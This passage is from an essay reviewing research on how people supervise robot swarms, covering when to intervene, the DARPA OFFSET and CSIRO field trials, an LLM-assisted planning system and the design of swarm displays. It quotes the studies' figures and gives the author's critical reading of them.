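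To find the best time, a computer needs to predict $x(s)$ and then $\tau$ for each candidate $s$. Linear dynamics make the prediction exact, and Nagavalli and colleagues characterise the best time analytically and give an algorithm for calculating it. In one of Sycara's formation demonstrations, the best time was 20.6 seconds, and a command at 10.0 seconds was too early. Another of her illustrations shows that a command given too early can do harm other than delay. An immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a later one brought them all there. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014), a student poster, reports a successful demonstration in which small wheeled robots switched from a square to a line, but gives no timings.

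### Did waiting help people?

The first evidence from human operators is weaker than the mathematics. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together was important. Operators could stop the robots, send them a heading, or switch on constraints that pushed close neighbours apart and pulled distant ones together.

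Each robot misread the commanded heading by a different random amount. Every two seconds it reset its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours', which gradually aligned connected robots. Averaging 40 independent errors would cut the typical error to about a sixth, but each new heading command introduced new errors, and the robots had to start averaging again.

Every participant completed three missions in random order. One had no communication delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took 10 seconds to come back, so participants waited 20 seconds to see a command's effect. The third had the same delays and a display that projected the robots' positions forward in time.

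| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With delays, people sent about a third fewer commands, and the swarm's connectivity was about a third higher. Connectivity is a graph measure that is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the robots become better linked. Walker and colleagues take this result as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

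I would be more cautious about using the table to judge whether waiting helps the mission. People without a delay waited least and found the most targets. The prediction display recovered most of the loss, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant, but people using it didn't beat the no-delay score. Walker and colleagues also never assigned anyone to wait. The waiting came with out-of-date information, so the two effects are hard to separate. A cleaner experiment would give everyone current information and vary only the minimum time between commands. Sycara's slides cite the study as showing that delayed input could improve performance, which is true of connectivity but not of the number of targets found.

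The study shows that the right moment depends on what the operator wants. People who switched on the constraints after most headings kept the swarm better connected but had larger heading errors. People who rarely used the constraints let the swarm reach agreement on more of their headings (74%) but covered less ground. The groups found similar numbers of targets.

### Whether people can learn the moment

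Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked participants to divert a swarm from the shape it was forming into another, and compared each person's timing with the computed best time. People learned to approximate the best time. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, add that in earlier work people almost always responded before the best time.

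People may act before the optimum because they bring the neglect-tolerance habit with them and treat every second of waiting as a loss. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. A test would need to compare novices with experienced robot supervisors, as one of the field trials below does. People may also be allowing for their own uncertainty about the best moment. In the three-robot example, a command given 5 seconds early completes the formation at 34.5 seconds, while one given 5 seconds late completes it at 39.5 seconds. Someone unsure of the best moment should therefore lean towards acting early, so an average response before the optimum isn't necessarily a mistake.

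Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found that performance could improve when the display made it easy to see the consensus variables, the quantities on which the robots must agree. In a formation, that could be each robot's position minus its assigned place in the shape, which becomes the same for every robot once the formation is right. Sycara explains that plain positions are harder to read because people recognise a group largely by its members moving together, and robots changing from one shape to another often don't move together.

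Li and colleagues had less success with a computer aid. Participants planned routes for 10 simulated robots by listing behaviours, such as "flock north" or "rendezvous", and how long each should last. Eleven of the 21 had the option of entering just the durations and letting an algorithm find the best order of behaviours. Access to the aid made no significant difference to path length, and the aided group completed 74.2% of the maps, compared with 76.6% for the others. On average, the aid produced only 25.3% of the aided group's sequences. It could take 8 seconds to respond, and it sometimes appeared not to account for obvious obstacles.

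In the trials where people used the aid, they needed fewer attempts (8.17 against 9.55). But they had chosen when to use it, so easier maps may account for some of the difference. More importantly for timing, the aid automated only the choice of what to do next. People still had to set the durations and so decide when to act, and earlier experiments had found that they acted too soon.

### When waiting costs the operator their influence

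Waiting before giving a command does not help with every swarm. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that choose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. The robots explore, return to a hub, advertise what they found, and commit once enough of them agree. An operator can place a beacon to attract them to a location.

A weak beacon attracts only robots already exploring nearby. Few robots are still exploring late in the process, so an operator who waits for the swarm to settle has few left to influence. A stronger beacon also sends robots out from the hub and works until the swarm decides, but it makes the operator's mistakes more harmful. When a simulated operator directed the swarm towards a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it, the swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with the strong beacon and no more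 than 21% with the weak one. The right time to give a command therefore depends partly on how strongly it overrides what the robots have learned for themselves.

### What carries over to learned policies

The researchers in these papers can compute the best input time because they know the equations. That requirement has been hard to relax, even within this line of work. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of Sasanka Nagavalli's thesis defence describes two algorithms. One handles general swarm behaviours but requires their durations in advance. The other finds both the order and durations of behaviours, but only when they are based on consensus.

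A neural-network policy has no such equation for a designer to solve, and it may never settle. The base-defence swarm in the wargame never settles, even though its rules are readable. Its search priorities keep shifting, so a commander has no final formation to wait for.

*Sequencing of multi-robot behaviors using reinforcement learning* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to choose the order and settings of ready-made behaviours. The computer learns part of the commander's job, but people still design the underlying controllers. The paper doesn't show how long a team with learned controllers needs between commands.

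Designers could measure the effect of delaying an order by saving the state of a simulated team, sending it the same new order after 0, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and comparing average scores over many runs. If the score only falls with delay, as neglect tolerance assumes, the commander should give that order immediately. If the score rises first, the commander should wait. The best delay could differ between orders and opponents, and the results would be only as good as the simulator. A team that met badly timed orders throughout training might also learn to cope with them, whereas one that never received an order halfway through a manoeuvre could respond strangely at any delay.

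These measurements would also help commanders decide whether to intervene, because a swarm that is still settling can look much like one that is failing. If 95% of regroupings finish within 20 seconds, disorder after 10 seconds is very little evidence of a problem, but a commander who still sees it after 40 has good reason to look closer.

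## Field trials with one commander and many robots

Outside a simulator, a supervisor also has to deal with flat batteries, lost radio links and robots that fall over. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested large robot teams in mock towns under its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme from the viewpoint of Northrop Grumman's team, who built the system they report on.

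### One operator and 174 vehicles

The team took part in six field experiments between March 2018 and November 2021. The last was at Fort Campbell, on an urban training site about 305 metres across with some 45 buildings. Northrop Grumman brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground rovers and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. One person controlled 174 of them, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The robots searched for printed markers that stood for enemy leaders, bombs, medics and other things. Some markers had a radio beacon that could disable any robot that came too close. A mission could last three and a half hours.

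One operator cannot steer 174 vehicles individually, because giving each one 15 seconds of attention would take nearly 44 minutes per round. The operator gave orders to groups of robots by drawing on a map. Drawing a circle, for instance, called up a tactic named "overhead scan". The operator could set the altitude, spacing and number of aircraft. The software then split the area into smaller regions and announced a job for each one. Robots replied with bids based on their distance from the job, battery and health. A central program picked the winners, which then navigated to their assigned regions on their own.

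Engineers wrote these tactics by hand in Python. An operator could chain them so that one started only if another had succeeded, or only if it had failed. A commander could therefore read the plan on the map before it ran. The execution was harder to follow, because the plan didn't show which aircraft would take which region or why a rover had stopped in the road.

Taranta and colleagues chose central assignment partly because it made clear which robots would take a task and when. They had also tried letting the robots share out jobs among themselves, so that a robot out of contact with the control station could still pick up work through its neighbours. This keeps a mission going when a radio link fails, but robots then take on new work while the operator has no direct contact with them.

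Hand-written tactics also made it easy to change the robots' rules between missions. At Fort Campbell, the team decided that aircraft with low batteries should land near a recovery point rather than at any clear spot. They rewrote the landing tactic and checked it in simulation within two hours, then flew it the same day on more than 70 aircraft. With a neural network, they would probably have had to retrain it and then look for side effects.

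Over the earlier experiments, the team had settled on a division of labour based on how much responsibility one person could handle.

| Role | What they watched | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | The map, reported finds and search coverage | The mission plan, through the operator |
| Swarm operator | The map and the progress of each tactic | Start, alter or cancel tactics, and order all aircraft to land |
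| Swarm health engineer | The radio network and each robot's components, video and logs | Fix faults remotely and command individual robots |

The operator could see that something had gone wrong, because a tactic's icon turned red when the tactic failed and a robot's colour changed after seven seconds without a message. The colours didn't show the cause, and finding it was the engineer's job. Taranta and colleagues, for example, describe orange as the colour for both a "killed" robot and one that had lost contact.

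At Fort Campbell, the commander used one display to find gaps in search coverage and change the plan. It showed unsearched ground in dark brown and recently seen ground in full colour, which faded to magenta over twenty minutes. A gap could mean that the tactic was poor or that three aircraft had lost their radios, and these problems call for different interventions. The commander would need to ask the engineer which it was.

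The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person counts only the operator. The full team had 13 or 14 people, including a commander, a health engineer, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and an engineer from the radio supplier. The four people in the main roles were all experts on the system, and they took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase because localisation and sensor errors kept the rovers from entering buildings. The trial is good evidence that one expert can give orders to that many vehicles, but testing whether an operator's interventions help requires running the same mission without them.

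### Search missions with and without an operator's control

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) did this with a much smaller team. They used the robots of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, whose team had tied for the top score in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. In that contest, robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets, ropes and mannequins.

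The study covers 16 missions. Four were earlier cave runs, totalling four hours, that the researchers analysed afterwards. The operator intervened only four times in those runs, mostly to send robots to new areas, and this led to two extra finds. The other 12 missions formed a controlled experiment on an outdoor test site in Brisbane. Each lasted 30 minutes, with 16 objects to find. Most runs used two tracked robots and one four-legged robot, and one pair of runs used a second four-legged robot. The robots divided the exploration by bidding for tasks, much as in OFFSET, while a machine-learned detector picked out possible objects.

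Two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, worked through three courses. On each course, they first did a run in which they could intervene freely, then one in which they could only confirm or reject the robots' finds. Safety staff followed the robots on both runs and could stop them.

| Objects found, out of 16 | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
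| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 and 81, but their lists for individual runs add up to 79, not 81, for the robots alone. The difference matches two objects that an operator confirmed after time ran out.

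Operator control helped overall, but seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of runs. On that course, an added obstacle had left a narrow gap. In the run without an operator, a robot got through the gap but then generated no new task for itself, and the team barely explored beyond it. An operator said afterwards that a short push by remote control or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. This is close to the best case for intervention, since the failure was visible, the fix was small and the gain was large. The other five pairs totaled 76 objects with an operator and 72 without, and three of those pairs were tied.

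Even the large gap may be partly luck, because the robots alone found twice as many objects, 14, in another run on the same course. With only six pairs, one bad run has a big effect on the total.

When the operators could intervene, they spent 70% of mission time in a mode where the robots acted for themselves but followed the operator's priorities or assigned tasks. They drove robots by remote control for only about two minutes per run. They usually stepped in to save time, to get a robot through a narrow gap or out of a dead end, to keep it off risky ground, or to send it somewhere unexplored. One operator also said that "panic" had led him to take over, and the other thought he had wanted to intervene more because robot troubles had put him in a bad mood. Neither panic nor a bad mood is evidence that a robot is failing, so both are likely to cause false alarms.

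Because the operators could only watch, they learned that some of the interventions they would have made were false alarms. One thought the paths the robots were choosing would leave them too little time, but the robots covered the ground anyway. "I think I predicted incorrectly," he said. An operator recalled an earlier cave run in which someone took over because they lacked confidence in the software, and the takeover rolled robots over and damaged them. There were also potential misses, where intervening might have prevented a failure. One operator would have moved a legged robot away from a grassy area where it later fell.

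Both operators said that watching the robots work alone had raised their opinion of them, and they expected to intervene less in future. One also thought it would be a good way to train new operators. It probably would, provided that trainees also see runs like the one in which the robots found only seven objects, so that they learn to recognise failures as well as to trust the robots.

Operators could also miss a fault because they were looking elsewhere. One said he couldn't know about a motor fault until he checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved, and he wanted alerts. Directing robots also took attention away from reviewing their detections. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't, and they rated the work as significantly more demanding. The run without control always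 came second, so operators may have been faster partly because they had already seen the course. Safety incidents were too rare to compare, with two when operators could intervene and three when they couldn't.

The experiment compares whole runs, so it can't show how many individual interventions were useful. An operator who made ten unnecessary corrections and one excellent one could still have the better run.

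### When novices and experienced supervisors step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied individual decisions. They ran CSIRO's exploration software in a simulator and asked 27 people to supervise one tracked robot. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of AI or robotics but were new to this simulator, and five were experienced.

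Every participant watched the same four recordings of a robot exploring tunnels. In three, the robot eventually got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the fourth, it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a shorter, unexplored one. Participants could intervene once per recording by placing a waypoint, which ended the recording. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next and compared the area it covered with the area it would have covered without the intervention.

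Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They relied on visible signs, such as a halt or a nearby wall, and acted on them quickly. More experienced people saw the same signs but gave the robot time to free itself, and intervened closer to the planned failure. One participant from the middle group described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

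Experienced supervisors were slower to act than novices. This counts against the explanation that people tend to command swarms too early because they have a habit of quick attention from supervising separate robots. The evidence is indirect, though, because the supervisors were waiting for a single robot to free itself, not for a swarm to settle (neglect benevolence).

After the intervention, the robot covered more ground when the intermediate or experienced group helped than when novices helped or no one did. Novices' interventions were not significantly better than leaving the robot alone. It's hard to say how much of this was due to timing, because the experienced group also chose better waypoints. They directed the robot away from the trouble, whereas in one tunnel the other groups sent it into a narrow passage.

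The recording with the repeated tunnel is the most worrying for anyone supervising a team. Here the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its real mistake late in the mission, and only a few participants spotted and corrected it. The robot never halted, so there was no obvious sign of trouble. A swarm could easily fail in the same way, with every unit moving smoothly while the group searches the wrong place.

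Jiang and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their interventions. Among the 19 who answered, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group 6.8 and the middle group 4.2, so a commander shouldn't use self-reported confidence to choose whom to trust with a team. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. That would work well if the robot can detect that it is stuck, but much less well if it repeats itself without detecting it.

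Several limitations make the timing result provisional. The experienced group was tiny, and the analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four, which probably makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is. Every recording contained a planned failure, so the study couldn't measure how often participants would interrupt a robot that wasn't going to fail. Participants also had only one robot to watch, so they didn't have to decide where to look.

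### A system in which a language model writes the plan

Engineers wrote OFFSET's tactics before the mission. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes much of the plan during the mission. The robots respond to accidents at a simulated chemical plant by fighting fires, rescuing casualties and repairing leaks.

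People first state the mission's rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order. Two simple rules could look like this:

$$\Box(\text{fire} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{fire out}) \qquad\qquad (\neg\,\text{repair})\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{casualty rescued}$$

The first rule means that any fire must eventually be put out. The second means that no repair may start until the casualty has been rescued. A program turns the rules into a diagram of every permitted order of tasks. The language model then proposes concrete steps for each task, and an optimiser assigns those steps to robots.

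The operator sees what the robots have recognised, the candidate plans, and a diagram of progress against the rules. They can correct a recognition error, choose or revise a plan, mark an area to search, or drive a robot themselves. For one gas fire, the first plan required a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to a plan that used water, and the drone found water 35 seconds later. An operator could see from the plan why the drone had changed its search, which is hard to tell from its movement alone.

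In simulation, one operator and 40 robots handled 41 tasks in 11 minutes. Chen and colleagues describe the operator's input as sparse, but counted 140 interface operations in that run, or one every 4.7 seconds. The physical trial was much smaller, with three operators and eight robots on a 16 by 14 metre model plant, and each operator still intervened about 16 times in 10 minutes. It therefore doesn't show that one person could command 40 robots in a real disaster.

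The system seems to make the work easier. In a study with 18 volunteers, workload ratings were 49% lower with the system than with planning by hand. The abstract reports this as a 49% drop in physiological stress, but according to the results section, the 49% comes from a questionnaire, and heart rate and skin measurements showed a drop in stress of only about 11%.

Human checking also improved the plans. The researchers' score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 without it. This result supports human involvement more strongly than a workload rating does, but it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. An operator who corrects most bad plans but needlessly delays many good ones could produce a high average score.

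Operators also have little time to check plans. In the physical trial, they spent an average of 14 seconds with the language model on each task, and typically had three candidate plans of about four steps each. An OFFSET operator could learn a tactic and its weaknesses over months, but these operators have to judge a new plan each time, even if every step is in plain language.

The logic can help with part of that judgement by ruling out plans that put tasks in a forbidden order. It can't show whether the robots have recognised the scene correctly. If a robot mistakes a small fire for a large one on camera, the plan can satisfy every rule and still send the robots to the wrong fire first. Operators used the interface most often to identify and verify what the robots had seen, which seems a sensible use of their attention.

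## What supervisors ask of a swarm, and what its movements and displays can tell them

Operators in the chemical-plant trial could read the robots' plan, but most swarms have no written plan, so a supervisor who sees a swarm behaving oddly first has to work out what to ask. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked 26 people who work on swarms about this problem.

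In the study's scenario, a hurricane has trapped people in debris, and a swarm of drones looks for them and recommends where to send rescue vehicles. In one case, the swarm suddenly stops on its way to the search area, and in the other, it misses some of the casualties. Participants suggested reasons for each failure and questions they would ask to debug it. The researchers sorted the responses into six categories.

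| Category | Explanations | Questions | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among units | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Why this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the units exchange? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why are this many units searching this area? |
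| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

These counts show what developers want to know. Nearly half the participants were researchers, and the others were PhD students, lecturers or people in industry; Naiseh and colleagues list no commanders. They also asked for debugging questions, which suit someone with time to fix the software. A commander with a minute to decide has little use for knowing how the designers chose the swarm's size. Agreement may have come first partly because of the missed casualties, which would naturally lead participants to suspect that some units saw a person and others didn't.

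The guesses about the stopped swarm are more useful to a supervisor. One participant thought the units were recharging as planned, and another thought the faster ones were waiting for the slower ones. A third wrote, "Probably the swarm has not stopped, it is just avoiding obstacles right now." If any of them is right, the supervisor should leave the swarm alone. If the units have lost contact with each other, the supervisor may need to step in, but the swarm could look the same on a map.

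One participant wanted to ask what would happen if a different group of robots did a task. This question bears more directly on whether to intervene than any of the others, because the answer compares the swarm's choice with an alternative.

Participants also warned that explanations can do harm. Reading one in an emergency could distract an operator and delay their reaction. If the data arrive late, the explanation may describe a state the swarm has already left, and one participant thought it might be better to hide such an explanation. Explanations from every unit would be too much to read. Naiseh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a filtered set, which also improved their trust and understanding.

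### Measuring the group from its tracks

The cheapest observation methods use only the units' tracks, meaning their positions and velocities over time. They need no access to the policy, so they work as well on a neural network as on hand-written rules. Let $x_i$ and $v_i$ be unit $i$'s position and velocity, and let $\bar{x}$ be the centroid, the average position of all $N$ units. Common measures of alignment ($A$), spread ($S$) and coverage ($C$) are

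$$A = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_i \frac{v_i}{|v_i|}\right| \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_i - \bar{x}| \qquad C = \frac{\text{cells searched}}{\text{all cells}}$$

Alignment is 1 when every unit has the same heading and 0 when the headings cancel out. Suppose four drones search a square 400 metres on a side, divided into 16 equal cells. They start at the centres of the four western cells and fly east side by side. After 100 metres, the southernmost drone turns round and flies back while the others carry on.

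| Distance each drone has flown | Alignment | Spread | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.0 | 100 m | 25% |
| 100 m, just before the turn | 1.0 | 100 m | 50% |
| 200 m | 0.5 | 128 m | 69% |

As soon as the drone turned, a supervisor could tell from the fall in alignment that something had changed. But the numbers would be the same if the drone had a low battery, had lost contact, or was going back to check a possible casualty. Alignment would also fall to 0.5 if two drones carried on east while the others turned north and south, which could be a sensible way to spread out.

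Some odd movement is also normal. The drones in the base-defence wargame move at random about a fifth of the time, so with all 50 in the air, around ten do so on any turn, and an odd move by one drone means almost nothing. The designers would need records of many normal missions and some failed ones to set a useful alarm on alignment.

Whether a mission counts as a success can also depend on the measure used. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, asked 31 people, mostly students, to help 20 simulated robots reach a target in a 120-metre square containing hazards. Each person did six five-minute tasks. The researchers counted how often different parts of the swarm finished within 12 metres of the target.

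| What had to be within 12 m | Share of 186 tasks |
|---|---|
| The nearest robot | 98% |
| The nearest half of the robots | 85% |
| The centroid | 67% |
| The nearest three-quarters | 63% |
| Every robot | 19% |

The abstract says that over half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks, but the results give that figure for the swarm's centroid. The centroid can reach the target even when no robot is near it. If half the swarm is 50 metres west of the target and the other half is 50 metres east, the centroid is exactly on the target.

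All these measures also left out robots that hazards had disabled. Participants lost a median of 7 out of 20 robots when the hazards moved and 3.5 when hazards appeared at scattered points, but the centroid finished about 6 metres from the target in both conditions. Losing a distant straggler can even improve the centroid score. A supervisor's display should therefore show losses next to any measure of position.

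Even a good measure of performance doesn't identify the cause of a problem. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), a review, gives the example of a team that collects earthquake victims too slowly. The fault could lie with the swarm, the person, or the way they interact. If the swarm is also breaking apart or its units are colliding, the swarm is probably contributing, but the supervisor still doesn't know whether to intervene more or less, because their own badly timed commands might be breaking it apart.

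About half of the survey's questions (29 of 57) concerned agreement, communication or hardware, which tracks can show only indirectly. Tracks are better suited to questions about where the units are and how many are in each area.

Adam Hepworth, Hussein Abbass and colleagues designed what they call information markers for shepherding, where one agent guides a group much as a sheepdog guides sheep. The markers are an organised collection of indicators, some about individual units and some about the group, that an outside observer can use to characterise a swarm. For the four drones above, the group indicators show that the formation has changed, and the unit indicators show which drone changed it. A supervisor then knows which battery and radio link to check, although the markers don't show why the drone turned.

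### Recognising a tactic after 20 time steps

A computer can also learn to infer hidden traits from tracks. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) simulated ten attacking drones chasing ten unarmed defenders. The attackers differed in two traits, which gave four possible tactics. If they could communicate, they divided the defenders among themselves; otherwise, several might chase the same one. If they used the better navigation method, they aimed for the point where they would intercept a moving target; otherwise, they flew towards its current position.

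The researchers generated 4,800 engagements, 1,200 for each tactic, and trained neural networks on the attackers' positions and velocities. On engagements held back for testing, the best network reached 97% accuracy after 20 time steps, about 15% of an average engagement. Guessing among the four tactics would give 25%. Using 58 steps improved accuracy by less than four percentage points. Nearly all the information was in the velocities, and removing the positions did not reduce accuracy.

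Accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers added heavy noise, with typical velocity errors of around half the attackers' top speed. Accuracy on the communication trait fell fairly little. It fell most on the navigation trait because the two ways of steering produce similar velocities, and the difference shrinks as an attacker closes in.

Watching for longer doesn't always help. Once few defenders are left, attackers that communicate also have to double up on targets, so they start to look like attackers that don't. The defenders' movements were useful because they gave the attackers something to react to. A supervisor may learn little about how a team divides up its work until the team has tasks to share.

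Peltier and colleagues had an enemy swarm in mind, but a supervisor could use the same technique to check their own. If a team is supposed to share out its targets and a classifier indicates that it isn't, the radio links may have failed. Suppose the links fail in 1% of observation windows and the classifier is right 97% of the time, whether or not they have failed. After an alarm, the chance of failure would be 25%, above the 17% threshold from the earlier example. If the classifier were only 80% accurate, the chance would be 4%, and the supervisor should look more closely before intervening.

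These figures hold only if the classifier works as well in the field as in the simulator, which is doubtful. In the simulator, every attacker used the same tactic throughout, and the network had a complete track for each one with no mix-ups between them. Peltier and colleagues looked at data from a real swarm competition, but it had only about ten engagements. Vehicle failures and communication problems, which a supervisor would want to detect, also made the records of little use for their study.

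A more basic difficulty is that a learned policy may produce a tactic that fits none of the classifier's four labels, and the classifier must still choose one. Suppose each drone has learned to take targets on its own side of the formation. The team would divide up its targets without exchanging any messages, but the classifier might well label it as communicating. A supervisor who believed the label would expect jamming to break up the team, and might intervene needlessly when jamming began. Peltier and colleagues didn't test tactics from outside the training set, so nobody knows how often this would happen. The designers could at least let the classifier report that a track matches nothing in its training data.

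Using a team's tracks to predict what it will do next is harder than using them to describe what it is doing now. Over a few seconds, momentum makes prediction easy. After that, each unit's actions depend on what it senses, and two drones on the same course may separate as soon as one detects something. Track data cover only situations the team has already met, so someone has to probe the policy itself to find out how the team would behave in a new one.

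### Showing every drone or a summary of the group

A display can include information that tracks leave out, if the units report it. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared two displays for supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best of several sites, move there, then repeat the process. The drones chose sites in the same honeybee-like way as the robots in the beacon experiment.

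One display showed each of the 800 drones as a dot, coloured by whether the drone was undecided, favoured a site, had committed to one or was moving there. The other showed each group as a box with four parts, one for each state, which grew brighter as more drones entered that state. This display also showed how much support each site had. With either display, operators could open windows with exact numbers and tell a group to investigate a site, abandon it or choose it.

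Twenty-eight participants used each display. About once a minute, they had to answer questions such as which groups were investigating a particular site or whether support for it would fall.

| | Individual drones | Group summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Best site chosen in simulation, no operator | 74% | 75% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |
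| Best site abandoned on the operator's order | 32% | 44% |

The most important comparison is with drones that had no operator. People who saw every drone chose the best site about as often as the drones did alone, so their interventions added speed (the drones alone took 4.8 minutes) but hardly any accuracy. Roundtree and colleagues report this gap of about one point as highly significant, but their test seems to compare single decisions with averages from simulation runs. People who saw the group summary chose the best site 14 points more often than the drones alone. This is some of the best evidence so far that a supervisor's display can improve the results of intervening, as well as the supervisor's answers to questions.

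The comparison wasn't randomised, however. The groups came from separate evaluations at two universities, with different software and screens, so some of the difference may come from the people or the equipment. The gap in correct answers may also overstate the summary's advantage, because the questions were mostly about groups and sites, which it was designed to show. Roundtree and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment on steering a swarm around obstacles, in which people did worse with abstract displays than with individual ones.

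The summary didn't prevent mistaken commands either. Its users more often told a group to abandon the best site, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some of these orders may have been deliberate, because operators also had to stop two groups from moving to the same place. Others may have been errors, since only half of each site's icon in the summary showed how good it was.

Some operators ordered the group to abandon a site, then repeated the order after the group had already obeyed it. A few drones had got lost when their hub moved and never received the order, so the display could still show support for the site. Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. This might prevent needless repeats, but it would also hide that some drones had not received the order. I would rather the display showed the order as accepted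 and listed the missing drones separately.

The same summary would be difficult to build for a neural-network policy. Engineers gave the honeybee-style drones four named states, and each drone could report which one it was in. A neural network usually has no such states. A designer could still summarise positions and headings, but that would leave out the information about support and commitment that made the drones' summary useful.

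### Whether awareness leads to better control

Asking operators questions during a mission is a standard way to measure situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, analysed awareness in the same 31 people who guided robots towards a target. The robots could find the target without help. The operators' main job was to read hazard alerts and mark dangerous cells on a tablet so that the robots would avoid them. Operators could also push robots along with a swipe.

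The researchers paused each task twice, hid the screen and asked participants 14 questions, such as where the robots were and how many might soon be lost. Participants also rated their own awareness after each task. In the second round of tasks, people who answered more questions correctly tended to finish with the robots' centroid closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse correlation). Perception and projection were more strongly linked to performance than understanding was.

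People's ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.51 between measured and self-rated awareness, which they treat as agreement. If the minus sign is right, people who knew more tended to rate themselves lower. Either way, a commander shouldn't rely on candidates' own ratings of how well they understand the swarm when choosing a supervisor. Confidence was a similarly poor guide in the tunnel experiment.

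The link between measured awareness and performance is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, which makes a chance result more likely. The study also had only one display and no runs without an operator, so it can't show that a better display would have raised awareness or that raising awareness would have brought the robots closer. People who are good at this kind of task may simply do well on both measures.

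Practice had no consistent effect on performance. Between the two rounds, the median distance from the centroid to the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with scattered hazards but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones. The change with spreading hazards was not significant. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that people could learn the interface, but the results support this only for scattered hazards.

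A small change to this design would test the decision to intervene. At each pause, the researchers could ask participants whether they would intervene and how. The researchers could then run the simulation from that moment many times, with and without the intervention, and count the misses and false alarms. If half the participants used a different display, the counts would show whether it helped them decide.

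## Predator and prey policies mapped point by point

Someone can find out how a unit would act in a situation its team hasn't met by placing a copy of it there in software and reading off the action its policy outputs. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for every point on a field and map the results. Their main test case is a simulated chase in which prey form groups, although the reward has no term for grouping.

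### Grouping without a reward for it

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, introduced the game. Predators and prey are discs on a flat square, and at each step a unit chooses its forward acceleration $a_F$ and its turn rate $a_R$. A predator scores +1 when it touches a prey, and the prey scores −1 but stays in the game. Both lose a little for effort, and in the version with walls they also lose 0.1 for touching one. The prey's reward at each step is therefore

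$$r = -[\text{caught}] - 0.01\,|a_F| - 0.1\,|a_R| - 0.1\,[\text{touching a wall}]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not.

Each unit senses its own position, velocity and heading. It also senses the relative positions and headings of up to six predators and six prey, sorted from nearest to farthest. The prey share one small neural network, and the predators share another. Li and colleagues trained three predators against ten prey for 2,000 episodes, then ran the prey network on 50 prey at once.

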